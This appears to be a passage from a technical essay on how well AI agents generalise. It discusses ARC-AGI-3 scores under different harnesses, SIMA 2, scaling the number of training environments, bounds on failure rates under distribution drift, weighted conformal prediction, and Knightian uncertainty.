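The scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes each picture of the game to the model and returns its move. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use memory features built by its company. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the older parts of a long conversation.

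| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the news site EconoTimes still reported the same two figures in late October. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still an eightfold increase in one generation of models.

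Sol's 38.3% is less certain. OpenAI obtained it with its own harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold increase, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

Both of Astra's scores come from the same network with the same training coverage, and only its memory during play differed. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. This suggests that on the standard harness it mostly lacked a good record of what it had already found out. A model that recognised each game from training would have had much less use for such a record, so the gap is good evidence for learning within the episode.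 ARC Prize's examination of the replays also supports this. Astra wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording for example which control lengthened which part of a mechanism and the order in which to use the controls.

The memory features are general-purpose, so the gap does not show that OpenAI supplied the answers. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts settings that are available to all of a provider's customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem. Astra's result does not show how much Opus 5 would gain from comparable features.

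A harness from Duke University shows how more specific help can fail. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a variant of one public game, up from zero without it, but in another game it scored zero with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but the evidence is weaker than that, because neither game is among the three that the paper names as the targets of such harnesses. The harness apparently carried over to one new game but not the other.

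### Preparation for the format and the size of the test

The private games are unpublished, but developers can still prepare for their format, which is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Anthropic has not explained the model's gain, and training on similar puzzles is one plausible cause.

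On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

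If he is right, part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 comes from wider coverage of one kind of game, and the rise overstates how well these models would do in other kinds of environment. The result would still not be just memorisation, because a developer who trained a model on thousands of imitation games would have had to guess at the mechanics of the private ones, which the studio had tried to keep distinct. The Witness results are for Opus 5, so they don't show how much of Astra's score depends on similar preparation.

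The semi-private set is itself a finite sample of 55 games. A score of 99.9% implies that Astra completed all of them, because failing the last level of one five-level game would lower the average by 0.6 points. If the games were independent draws from one distribution, 55 successes out of 55 would put the failure rate in further games below about 5%, with 95% confidence. This bound would apply only to games that this studio designs and that at least two of ten testers can complete.

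ARC Prize states that the benchmark has a tightly bounded scope, with deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, and does not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The games also leave room to experiment, because a player who presses the wrong key only loses a move or has to repeat a level. A robot that tests a slippery floor by driving fast towards a shelf may crash and not get another attempt.

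### Commercial games and generated worlds

Ordinary video games are a better test than ARC-AGI-3 of whether general knowledge helps an agent in a new environment, because ARC-AGI-3 excludes most of what a model could have learned from the internet. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent, built on the company's Gemini model, that sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse as a human player does. The team trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, then tested it in games that were not part of this training.

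SIMA 2 was tested in ASKA, a game in which the player builds a Viking village, and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, such as mining coal or fighting zombies. It completed tasks in 26 of the 50 kinds, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed only two. People who had never played either game succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA on their first attempts at a selection of the tasks. The team judges that SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but warns against a close comparison because people tended to run out of time while the agent explored badly.

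Neither general knowledge nor practice in many games was enough by itself. Without any game training, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 is built on completed 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. SIMA 1 had practised in many games but still did poorly in new ones. SIMA 2 combined general knowledge with game practice and did much better, perhaps because an agent that already knows what a campfire is only has to learn how to walk to it.

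An obvious objection is that the new games were not very different from the training games. The team acknowledges that ASKA and Minecraft resemble them, because in all of them the player explores open country, gathers materials, fights and builds. Valheim, one of the training games, is like ASKA about Vikings who chop wood and build shelters. The agent had not been trained to play Minecraft, but it may have learned about the game from the many texts and pictures on the internet. ASKA is the cleaner test, since it only became available in June 2024.

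To test SIMA 2 further from its training games, the team tried it on The Gunk, a story-driven game with a suction tool unlike anything in training. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions along the way. It read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out which mouse button to keep pressed. The team also placed it in photorealistic streets and landscapes from Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds, and it reached places named in its instructions. These demonstrations show that the agent can succeed, but they don't include success rates. The generated worlds also come from the same company as SIMA 2 and use the same controls.

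SIMA 2 improved considerably by practising in a new environment, though this shows adaptation rather than zero-shot performance. It initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, which a Gemini model judged, it passed the success threshold on every task.

### Varying the number of training environments

DeepMind's tests did not vary the number of training games, so they can't separate the effect of breadth from that of a better underlying model. Several studies of language-model agents have varied the number of training environments. In the most controlled of these, *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates unlimited problems of one kind and checks the answers. One produces lists to sort, another Sudoku puzzles, another functions to integrate.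 They set 50 aside at random for testing, then trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others with otherwise identical settings.

Every model did better on the 50 unseen kinds of problem when it had trained on more kinds. Even one environment supplies endless new problems, so the number of problems can't explain the difference. The Procgen researchers had found something similar for game levels, but here each added environment brought a new kind of problem instead of a new arrangement of the same game.

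Studies of agents that use software tools report that training on more environments raises scores, but that the gains shrink as the number grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four sets of test tasks rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The largest gains came before the number reached 500. *EnvScaler* (2026) used language models to write 191 simulated software systems for about one dollar each. Its gains were steepest over the first 20 environments and then slowed. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, although its last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before.

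*EnvScaler* made its smaller training sets by removing environments from the full set, which also removed their practice material. Some of its improvement may therefore come from more data rather than greater variety. A comparison in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) is less open to this doubt because the more varied set was smaller. Training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments improved a model's mathematics results more than training on 25,000 real programming problems, though mathematics was not part of the training. But the two sets differed in source as well as variety.

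Some kinds of resemblance between training and test environments matter more than others. *EnvScaler* ranked its training environments by how closely the descriptions of their topics and tools matched those of the test environments. Training on the most similar half and training on the least similar half gave similar results, and both clearly beat no training. If the gains had come simply from covering the test topics, the most similar half should have helped more. The paper concludes that the model had learned general habits of using tools.

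But all of these environments presented tools to the model in much the same way. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the interface too. They trained each of two language models in one of five text-based environments at a time and tested it in the other four. The larger model gained about 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, but only 3.4 in the others.

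Some of the transfers were much better or worse than this average. Training on answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 28.59 to 47.07, because the model had learned to search for the key details. The score fell to 10.25 after training in BabyAI, a small grid world that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on this list and often failed to produce a valid action in an environment without one. The agent in CoinRun had similarly come to depend on a design choice in its training environment, the coin's fixed position.

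Training on all five environments gave good results in each of them, but left no unseen environment to test the agent on. With only five interfaces, an agent can easily rely on a feature that most of them share. Whether training on hundreds of environments would prevent this depends on whether their designers vary the interface as much as the topic.

Most of these studies also test on environments similar in origin to the training set. Zeng and colleagues randomly selected their 50 unseen environments from their own 400. They call these environments out-of-distribution, but by the definitions used here they come from the same distribution, since the same people wrote them under the same principles. The result shows convincingly that training on more environments improves generalisation to others from the same source.

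The same study's test on six established benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic gives better evidence of generalisation beyond the family of training environments. Training on all 400 environments raised the average score by 3.37 points, starting from a model whose previous training had stopped helping. Continuing that previous training, with over three times the computing time, added only 0.49 points. So broad training does help outside the family, but modestly. The tool-use studies support the same conclusion with benchmarks that other groups built, though those benchmarks are also simulations.

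### Replica websites and live ones

WebShop is a simulated shop, so the gain from search practice is evidence of transfer from one simulator to another. Developers train web agents on replicas because a real shop would charge for every practice purchase and could not be reset afterwards. To measure how performance changes between a replica and the real site, a tester would have to give the same agent the same tasks on both. With 100 tasks on each site and success rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

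If the agent did clearly worse on the live site, the tester would also need to know why. The replica may have been inaccurate from the start, for instance because it left out pop-up windows or slow pages, which its builders could then add. Or it may have been exact when it was built, and the shop has since moved its checkout button. Training on a thousand other replicas might make an agent less sensitive to where a button is. But if they all date from the same year, they contain no examples of how shops will look after the next redesign.

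## How a guarantee weakens when the distribution of problems drifts

A web agent trained on this year's replica shops will still be in use after the real shops redesign their pages, and the delivery robot will enter buildings built after it passed its test. Even if the company's generator matched its customers' buildings perfectly on the day of that test, the bound on the robot's failure rate rises as the distribution of buildings changes. We can calculate the size of the rise with simple theory, but only if we assume how fast the distribution changes.

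### The largest possible change in a failure rate

Take a policy that nobody retrains, and let *A* be the set of warehouses in which it fails. Its failure rate is *p*(*A*) under the test distribution and *q*(*A*) under a later one. The two rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance TV(*p*, *q*), because that is the largest difference for any event:

|*q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)| ≤ TV(*p*, *q*)

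If outcomes within each warehouse are also random, each warehouse has a probability of failure between 0 and 1, and the same inequality holds for the average of these probabilities. If the return lies between *a* and *b*, the average return can change by at most (*b* − *a*) times the distance.

After 1,000 fresh warehouses without a failure, the robot's failure rate is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Now let the distribution move by at most 0.1 percentage points a week in total variation distance. The distance over several weeks can't exceed the sum of the weekly distances, so after *k* weeks the bound is

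0.3% + *k* × 0.1%

The bound rises to 1.3% after ten weeks and 5.5% after a year. A more thorough test at the start barely lowers the bound after a year. With 30,000 warehouses and no failures, it starts at 0.01% but still reaches 5.2%.

These figures are worst cases. For the failure rate to reach 5.5%, it would have to start at the top of its permitted range, and every week's change would have to replace buildings where the robot succeeds with buildings where it fails. Real drift usually does less harm. Suppose the robot fails in 0.1% of wide-aisled warehouses and 0.5% of narrow-aisled ones, and the share of narrow ones grows from 25% to 35%. The distribution moves by 10 percentage points, but the failure rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.24%.

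Some drift does no harm. If every customer paints a grey floor blue, the old and new distributions have no building in common, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound is useless, but a robot that navigates by laser will work exactly as before. If customers widen their aisles, the failure rate may even fall.

The weekly figure of 0.1 points has to come from a source other than the test. One program generated all the simulated warehouses with the same settings, so there is no drift among them, even if customers' behaviour is changing.

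The result also depends on where the drift is measured. The figure of 0.1 points applied to whole warehouses. If the company knows only how much the physics of a single step can change, the errors may build up over a long shift. Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove a bound of this kind for a fixed policy. From one episode to the next, the probabilities of the next state may change by at most ε_P in total and the expected reward by at most ε_R. Over *k* episodes, the policy's expected return then changes by at most

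*k* · [ β·R_max·ε_P/(1 − β)² + ε_R/(1 − β) ]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward in a step, and the discount factor β makes a reward *t* steps ahead count for β^*t* of its value. With β = 0.99 and R_max = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. A change of only 0.001 in the transition probabilities per episode could alter the return by 9.9, so after about 20 episodes the bound allows almost any return. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the bound is exact, but it uses β = 0, so only the first step counts and the example doesn't show that performance over long episodes really deteriorates this fast.

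### Recent environments and old ones

The company can update its evidence by recording how the robot does in each new customer's building. To estimate the failure rate in the next building, it averages the results from the last *w* buildings. Increasing *w* makes the estimate less noisy but includes older buildings, drawn from a distribution that has since changed.

The noise is about σ/√*w*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. For the drift, let the distribution move by at most γ with each new building. The building *j* places back then comes from a distribution within *j*γ of the next one, and the average over the whole window is about γ*w*/2. The total error is roughly

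E(*w*) = σ/√*w* + γ*w*/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the error that remains:

*w* = (σ/γ)^(2/3)  and  E = 1.5 · σ^(2/3) · γ^(1/3)

As the drift slows, the best window grows as γ^(−2/3) and the remaining error shrinks as γ^(1/3).

Suppose the robot fails in about 20% of buildings, so σ = √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The distribution moves by up to 0.1 percentage points a week, and the company gets results from five new buildings every two weeks, so γ is 0.04 points per building. Errors below are in percentage points.

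| Buildings in the window | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 32.0 | 33.0 |

The totals add a typical error from noise to a worst-case error from drift, so they are only a rough guide. But they show that a company with twelve years of records may do best to use only about the last nine months.

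The remaining error is proportional to the cube root of γ, the drift per new building, so halving the error requires γ to be eight times smaller. The company can't make its customers change more slowly, but collecting results eight times as fast has the same effect. With 20 new buildings a week instead of 2.5, the best window is 400 buildings and the error is 3 points.

Simulating a million more warehouses with the old generator reduces the noise to almost nothing but leaves the drift error unchanged, because the generator reproduces buildings as they were when the programmers wrote it. If customers' buildings have drifted by 5 points since then, the estimate can still be wrong by 5 points.

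Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022), in *Beyond IID*, study several business decisions made with unlimited old data, when every past observation comes from a distribution within a distance ε of the future one. In one of these problems, a manager must choose how much stock to hold before knowing the demand. Even with unlimited data, the worst-case loss compared with the best decision stays proportional to ε, and no way of using the data improves on that rate.

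How much harm a given ε does depends on the decision. Besbes and colleagues study a seller who sets one price for customers whose willingness to pay is unknown. If every past customer would have paid exactly £10 and every future one will pay at most £9.99, a price of £10, the best choice on past data, sells nothing. They show that when all values can shift slightly, the price that was best on past data can perform arbitrarily badly, while a suitably reduced price loses little. Similarly, a robot that needs the full width of a 1.2-metre aisle to turn round will be unable to turn if customers start building aisles of 1.19 metres.

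### Learning under bounded drift

The window calculation estimated the failure rate of one fixed policy. A company that retrains its robot on recent buildings must also correct for the search among policies, as it did when the distribution was fixed. Researchers worked out this correction in the 1990s for programs that learn to classify examples, assuming that consecutive distributions differ by at most some Δ. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) recounts that the achievable error is of order (*d*Δ)^(1/3), with the same cube root as before, and that no method can do better in general. Here *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. Multiplying *d* by eight doubles the error, so drift harms a flexible learner more than a simple one.

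Mohri and Muñoz Medina replace the usual distance between distributions with one that ignores harmless changes. Their discrepancy between two distributions is the largest change in expected loss that any candidate rule would suffer in going from one to the other. If none of the candidate policies looks at the colour of the floor, painting every floor blue produces a discrepancy of zero. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

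loss on the next distribution ≤ average loss on *T* past examples + 2R + average discrepancy + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2*T*))

M is the largest possible loss, and R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the candidates can fit random noise. The average discrepancy is the mean distance from each past distribution to the upcoming one. More examples shrink R and the last term but not the average discrepancy, which tends to grow as the record reaches further back.

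For a robot, a whole run through a building can count as one example, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds. But retraining on customers' buildings is difficult in practice, because the company knows only how its installed policy did in each one. To find out how other policies would have done there, it would have to scan the buildings and simulate them, or send the robots back.

Someone also has to supply Δ. According to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), earlier methods needed either to know the drift in advance or to have several samples from each distribution, from which they could estimate it. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed both requirements. Their algorithm never estimates the drift. It only asks whether doubling the window would help:

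1. Begin with the latest example.
2. Compare the latest *r* examples with the latest 2*r*, using the candidate rule whose average loss differs most between the two sets.
3. If the difference is small enough to be noise, double the window and repeat.
4. If it is larger, stop and train on the latest *r*.

Suppose the robot failed in 20% of the last 100 buildings, 19% of the last 200 and 11% of the last 400. The change from 20% to 19% could easily be noise, so the window grows to 200. The drop to 11% means the robot failed in only 3% of the older 200 buildings, so conditions have probably changed. A simplified version of the algorithm would therefore stop at 200. The proof uses much more conservative thresholds.

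Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best that a window could achieve if the drift were known. Their algorithm can do better than methods that know Δ. If the distribution moves by 0.1 points one week and back again the next, it never gets far from where it started. A method that adds up the weekly changes will unnecessarily discard old data that theirs can keep. For the robot that passed 1,000 tests, the bound after a year of such movement would be 0.4% instead of 5.5%.

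However, the guarantee applies to the distribution at the time of the latest example. It covers the next building only if the next change is also small, and no record of past buildings can establish that. A company with dated records can at least check whether its customers' buildings have drifted in the past. If it gave the algorithm 10,000 simulated warehouses instead, the algorithm would very probably detect no drift, use nearly all of them and give almost the same guarantee as for i.i.d. data, which would be correct for the generator that produced the warehouses.

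### Prediction intervals that favour recent cases

A guarantee may also concern a single prediction. Suppose the company tells each customer when the robot will finish its shift. It has the prediction errors from 99 earlier shifts, and the 90th smallest of these is 12 minutes, so it promises the predicted time plus or minus 12 minutes. If all 100 shifts are i.i.d., the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This method, called conformal prediction, works with any predictor and any distribution, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

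Drift breaks this requirement. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore give each past case *i* a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, with more weight on cases that probably resemble the new one. They prove that coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true value, falls short of its target by at most

Σ *wᵢ* · TV(*Z*, *Zⁱ*) / (1 + Σ *wᵢ*)

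*Z* is the whole sequence of past cases followed by the new one, and *Zⁱ* is the same sequence with the new case and case *i* exchanged. If the exchange doesn't change the sequence's distribution, as with i.i.d. cases, every distance is zero and no coverage is lost, whatever the weights. When the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the new case and case *i*. The bound also holds if the distances are computed from the prediction errors alone, so changes that don't affect the errors don't increase it.

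A natural choice is to multiply the weight by some ρ below 1 for each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most ε per case, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With the earlier drift of 0.04 points per case and a target of 90%:

- With ρ = 0.99, the loss is at most 8 points, so coverage is at least 82%.
- With ρ = 0.95, the loss is at most 1.6 points, so coverage is at least 88.4%.
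- With ρ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.8 points, but the interval is infinitely wide. The past cases have a total weight of less than 9, against 1 for the new case, whose error could be anything. That leaves less than 90% of the weight on errors the company has seen.

An abrupt change is harder to deal with. If the most recent change happened *k* cases ago, the loss is at most ρ^*k*. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is about 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300, so the guarantee is weakest just after the change.

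Barber and colleagues used Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999 to measure how drift affects coverage. They predicted how much electricity two states would transfer between them from the price and demand in each state. At each of 3,444 time points, taken in order, they fitted the model to the records up to that point and computed an interval for the next one. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered only 85.2% of the true values, so it missed 14.8% instead of 10%. They then put the same records in random order, which removes the drift but changes nothing else, and coverage rose to 89.9%. This is strong evidence that the order of the data caused the shortfall.

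With ρ = 0.99, coverage on the original records was 89.0%. When the model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary method's. The ordinary method did worst in a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the transfers were unusually noisy, and then recovered, rather than declining steadily as in the worst-case calculation. Barber and colleagues replayed historical records, so the result excludes the effects of a working system, such as operators who notice the errors and respond.

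The order in which cases arrive can matter even when nothing changes over time. In another experiment, Barber and colleagues used data from US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 in all other counties. Their ordinary 90% intervals contained the actual change in 74.3% of those counties. A company whose first customers are all large retailers in one region would be making a similar prediction about its other customers.

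The bound on the lost coverage holds for any data, but Barber and colleagues acknowledge that it is meaningless when the distances are large. Users must choose the weights in advance, from a general idea of how the data may change. Nobody can compute the distances from a single sequence of cases, and it is still unknown whether the data could show when the loss will be large. The loss also adds to the permitted rate of misses. An extra 1.6 percentage points may be tolerable for a guarantee about finishing times that already fails 10% of the time, but it raises a permitted accident rate from 0.1% to 1.7%.

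### Tasks that change by a rule

In the results so far, the guarantee becomes very weak when the drift is large. *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (Pentina and Lampert, 2015) builds on Baxter's model of learning from a series of related tasks and shows that even a large drift can be manageable if it is regular.

They first keep the distribution of tasks fixed and drop only the assumption that the tasks are independent. Their example is a series of chess games in which the same player may appear more than once. The guarantee keeps the same form but tightens more slowly as the number of tasks grows. If 200 warehouses belong to 20 chains, and the ten buildings in each chain resemble one another, the uncertainty about new buildings is about the same as with 20 independent warehouses.

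When the distribution changes from task to task, the learner no longer looks for a single solution that suits all tasks. It looks for a transfer algorithm, a procedure that solves each task using its own data and data from the previous task. In one example, a program must separate two groups of points in a plane, and the whole picture turns by 30 degrees between tasks. A classifier that is correct on the first task gives the opposite answers after six turns. But a procedure that turns the previous data by 30 degrees, adds the new data and trains on both works equally well every time.

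Pentina and Lampert assume that the expected performance of each transfer algorithm stays constant over time, given what happened up to two tasks earlier. Under this assumption, the uncertainty about how well an algorithm will do on the next task shrinks roughly as 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of tasks so far. The distribution can therefore drift any distance, as long as the algorithm can adjust for the drift. If aisles became 2% narrower every year, the company could train each year's robot on last year's floor plans with all the aisles narrowed by 2%.

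They call the assumption natural because without it, an algorithm that worked on every task so far might fail on the next. That is a reason to want the assumption to be true, but it isn't evidence for it. Instead of assuming that tomorrow's buildings will resemble today's, we are now assuming that tomorrow's change will resemble today's. A company with ten years of floor plans can check whether the narrowing has been regular, but it has only nine year-to-year changes to compare, no matter how many buildings it has for each year. Simulated warehouses provide no changes to compare unless the programmers build one into the generator, and then the robot learns the programmers' guess about how warehouses change.

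Some later work applies the same idea to agents. In *Time-Variant Variational Transfer for Value Functions* (2020), Canonaco, Soprani and colleagues transfer an agent's estimates of future reward between tasks when the distribution of tasks changes over time, and they use the pattern in that change. In *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (2024), each task may come from a different distribution. The agent keeps a probability distribution over policies and updates it as tasks arrive by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. The initial prior is difficult to choose here too.

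### A budget for change

A limit on each week's change excludes a sudden jump, such as a new safety regulation that makes every customer rebuild in the same month. Some theory of nonstationary reinforcement learning instead limits the total change over a whole period. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) lets the rewards and the transition probabilities change at any time, provided that the total change in each stays within its own variation budget. A budget of 5 points a year allows 50 weekly changes of 0.1 points or one change of 5 points in a single day.

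Cheung and colleagues study an agent that learns while it works, from a sliding window of recent experience. They measure its dynamic regret, which is how much less reward it collects than an agent that always follows the best policy for current conditions. Like many learning agents, it is optimistic, meaning it assumes that an action it is unsure about is as good as the data allow, so that it will try the action and learn more. They found that under drift it helps to make the agent more optimistic than the noise in the data would justify. A second version of their algorithm achieves the same regret bound without being told how much conditions can change.

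Even with this guarantee, a company that doesn't know the variation budget doesn't know its regret, because the regret still depends on how much the world changes. The guarantee also covers total regret over the whole period, not regret during the first work shift after an abrupt change, when the robot may perform worst. It applies only to an agent that keeps learning in the customer's building, so it doesn't cover zero-shot performance.

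*NS-Gym*, a toolkit for simulating changing decision problems, compares ten models of such problems. Seven assume that the change is bounded, and the agent knows the new conditions in only two. *NS-Gym* also notes that detecting a change is much easier than knowing its consequences. A car trained on videos without rain can easily detect that rain is unfamiliar, but it can't tell from this how rain will affect its movement.

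### Forecasting a policy's performance

If a policy is getting steadily worse, its recent average will overstate how well it does next. A robot that succeeded in 95% of deliveries in January, 94% in February, 93% in March and 92% in April averages 93.5%, but a straight line through the four months gives 90% for June. Chandak and colleagues use forecasts like this to decide when a new policy is safe to install.

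The method uses records of past episodes. A candidate policy did not act in those episodes, so the method first estimates how well it would have done by giving more weight to episodes in which the policy that did act made choices the candidate is likely to make. It then fits a smooth curve to these estimates over time and extends the curve into the future. To estimate the forecast's uncertainty, it randomly flips the signs of the differences between the curve and the estimates, which produces many artificial histories as noisy as the real one, and makes a forecast from each. The candidate replaces the trusted policy only if a pessimistic forecast for the candidate is better than an optimistic forecast for the trusted policy.

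They prove that the forecast interval contains the true future performance with the stated probability as the number of past episodes grows. The proof requires that performance follow a curve of the chosen form, apart from independent noise, and that the old policies tried each relevant action with some minimum probability, because otherwise there is nothing to estimate from. Assuming a curve specifies what the future will look like, which a bound on the weekly change does not. The assumption gives much more useful numbers when it is true, but if the trend ends in April, the forecast for June is wrong while the recent average may be about right.

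The company can check the forecasting method against its own history by fitting the curve to the first 40 weeks of last year, forecasting the remaining 12 and comparing the forecasts with what happened. A good result would support the method for changes like last year's. The company can't run this check on its 200 simulated warehouses, because they have no dates.

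## Problems that no one could have listed in advance

A forecast made from dated records assumes that the next change will be of the same kind as earlier ones. But a customer may start using drones to fetch parcels from the top shelves, and the company's generator never produced a warehouse with anything flying in it. Such a warehouse lies outside the support of *p*, the distribution that the designers wrote down.

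Let ε be the share of future buildings that the generator could never produce. Even if all the others follow *p* exactly, the company can promise only that the failure rate is at most

(1 − ε)·*f* + ε

where *f* is the bound from the test. If *f* is 0.3% and ε is 2%, this comes to 2.3%, and a million further tests would lower it only to 2%. The company can estimate ε from its own records. If 8 of its last 400 customers had something that the generator lacked, ε is about 2%, as long as surprises keep arriving at the same rate. The estimate gives no information about what the next surprise will be, how much damage it could do or how the robot should respond.

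### Knight's distinction and Friedman's reply

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can measure. An insurer with records of 100,000 similar houses can calculate roughly how many will burn in a year, so fire is a risk in Knight's sense. Someone who starts an unusual business has no such records and so faces uncertainty. Knight thought the difference so great that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage and applies the idea to AI. It also quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who argue that nobody could have stated the probability of the wheel's invention beforehand, because identifying that event would have meant inventing the wheel.

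Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". One way to find such a number is to offer a bet. Suppose a warehouse manager would pay up to £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if a problem missing from the simulator stops the robot this year. She is behaving as if the probability were 20%, even if she has no records of such problems.

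This works as a description of how people choose, but the company's customers need a number they can rely on. Another manager with the same information might pay only £5, and without records nobody could tell whose estimate was more accurate. The bet also covers only whether something unlisted happens. To decide whether the robot should stop, reverse or call for help, the company would need to know how each action would turn out, which depends on the problem.

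Theorists can list many more possibilities than a manager can. Legg and Hutter's universal prior gives some probability to every computable warehouse, but it can't be computed, so nobody can train a robot with it. Even if Friedman is right in principle, the robot will still meet problems to which its training gave no probability.

### How the unforeseen becomes the designer's job

Lehman and colleagues call an agent robust to Knightian uncertainty if it can succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in new situations that nobody could foresee. They argue that reinforcement learning researchers largely overlook this ability because of how they state their problems.

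The argument starts from the fixed world of the Markov decision process and the unchanging distribution usually paired with it. Two further conventions limit how far ahead the agent looks. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a reward 1,000 steps ahead only about 0.004% of its full weight, so a disaster that far off has almost no effect on training. Training also treats each episode as separate, so a robot that strains its motors to finish its shift slightly faster scores better in every episode, even though the wear accumulates over its working life.

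Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt, but Lehman and colleagues argue that it still assumes a fixed world, now in the form of a fixed distribution over tasks. In a typical set-up, the best agent works out which familiar task it faces and then carries out a solution it learned in training. Rimon and colleagues described an agent that does this when it looks for a goal hidden on a semicircle. If the goal were at the centre of the circle instead, the agent might sweep the semicircle indefinitely, because no training task rewarded it for looking elsewhere.

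The experimenter has to anticipate which tasks an agent might face in order to specify the distribution over them, and methods for making agents more robust require similar specifications. Domain randomisation requires a range for every physical property that is varied, and robust reinforcement learning requires assumptions about how far the rewards or the dynamics may change. These specifications cover different values of known properties, but many surprises involve something new. For example, if a simulator has no drones, adding noise to the movement of every object in it won't create one.

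Lehman and colleagues also claim that optimising against the listed risks can increase an agent's exposure to unlisted ones. For example, suppose a robot can keep 20 minutes of charge in reserve, but doing so lowers its score by 1 point per shift. The simulated chargers never break, so the reserve is never useful, and a thoroughly optimised policy will give it up. If getting stranded in a real building would lower the score by 50 points, the reserve is worth keeping when chargers fail in more than one shift in 50. A less optimised robot might have kept it by accident. The paper's own example is an aeroplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination, which is slightly better in normal conditions and dangerous in unexpected ones.

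They support this claim with examples and reasoning but don't measure how often it happens. More training can also help with unlisted problems. It helped modestly when Zeng and colleagues trained language models on 400 kinds of problem. The claim is most convincing for precautions like the reserve, which have a drawback and no benefit in every training environment.

### An unfamiliar mushroom

A neural network produces an output for any input, however different from its training data. Lehman and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that decides which mushrooms to eat. In training, cap size and thickness are enough to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones, and the network learns a boundary between them. When the agent then meets an unknown species whose features resemble those of edible mushrooms, the network may classify it as edible, but the agent would do better to leave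 it alone.

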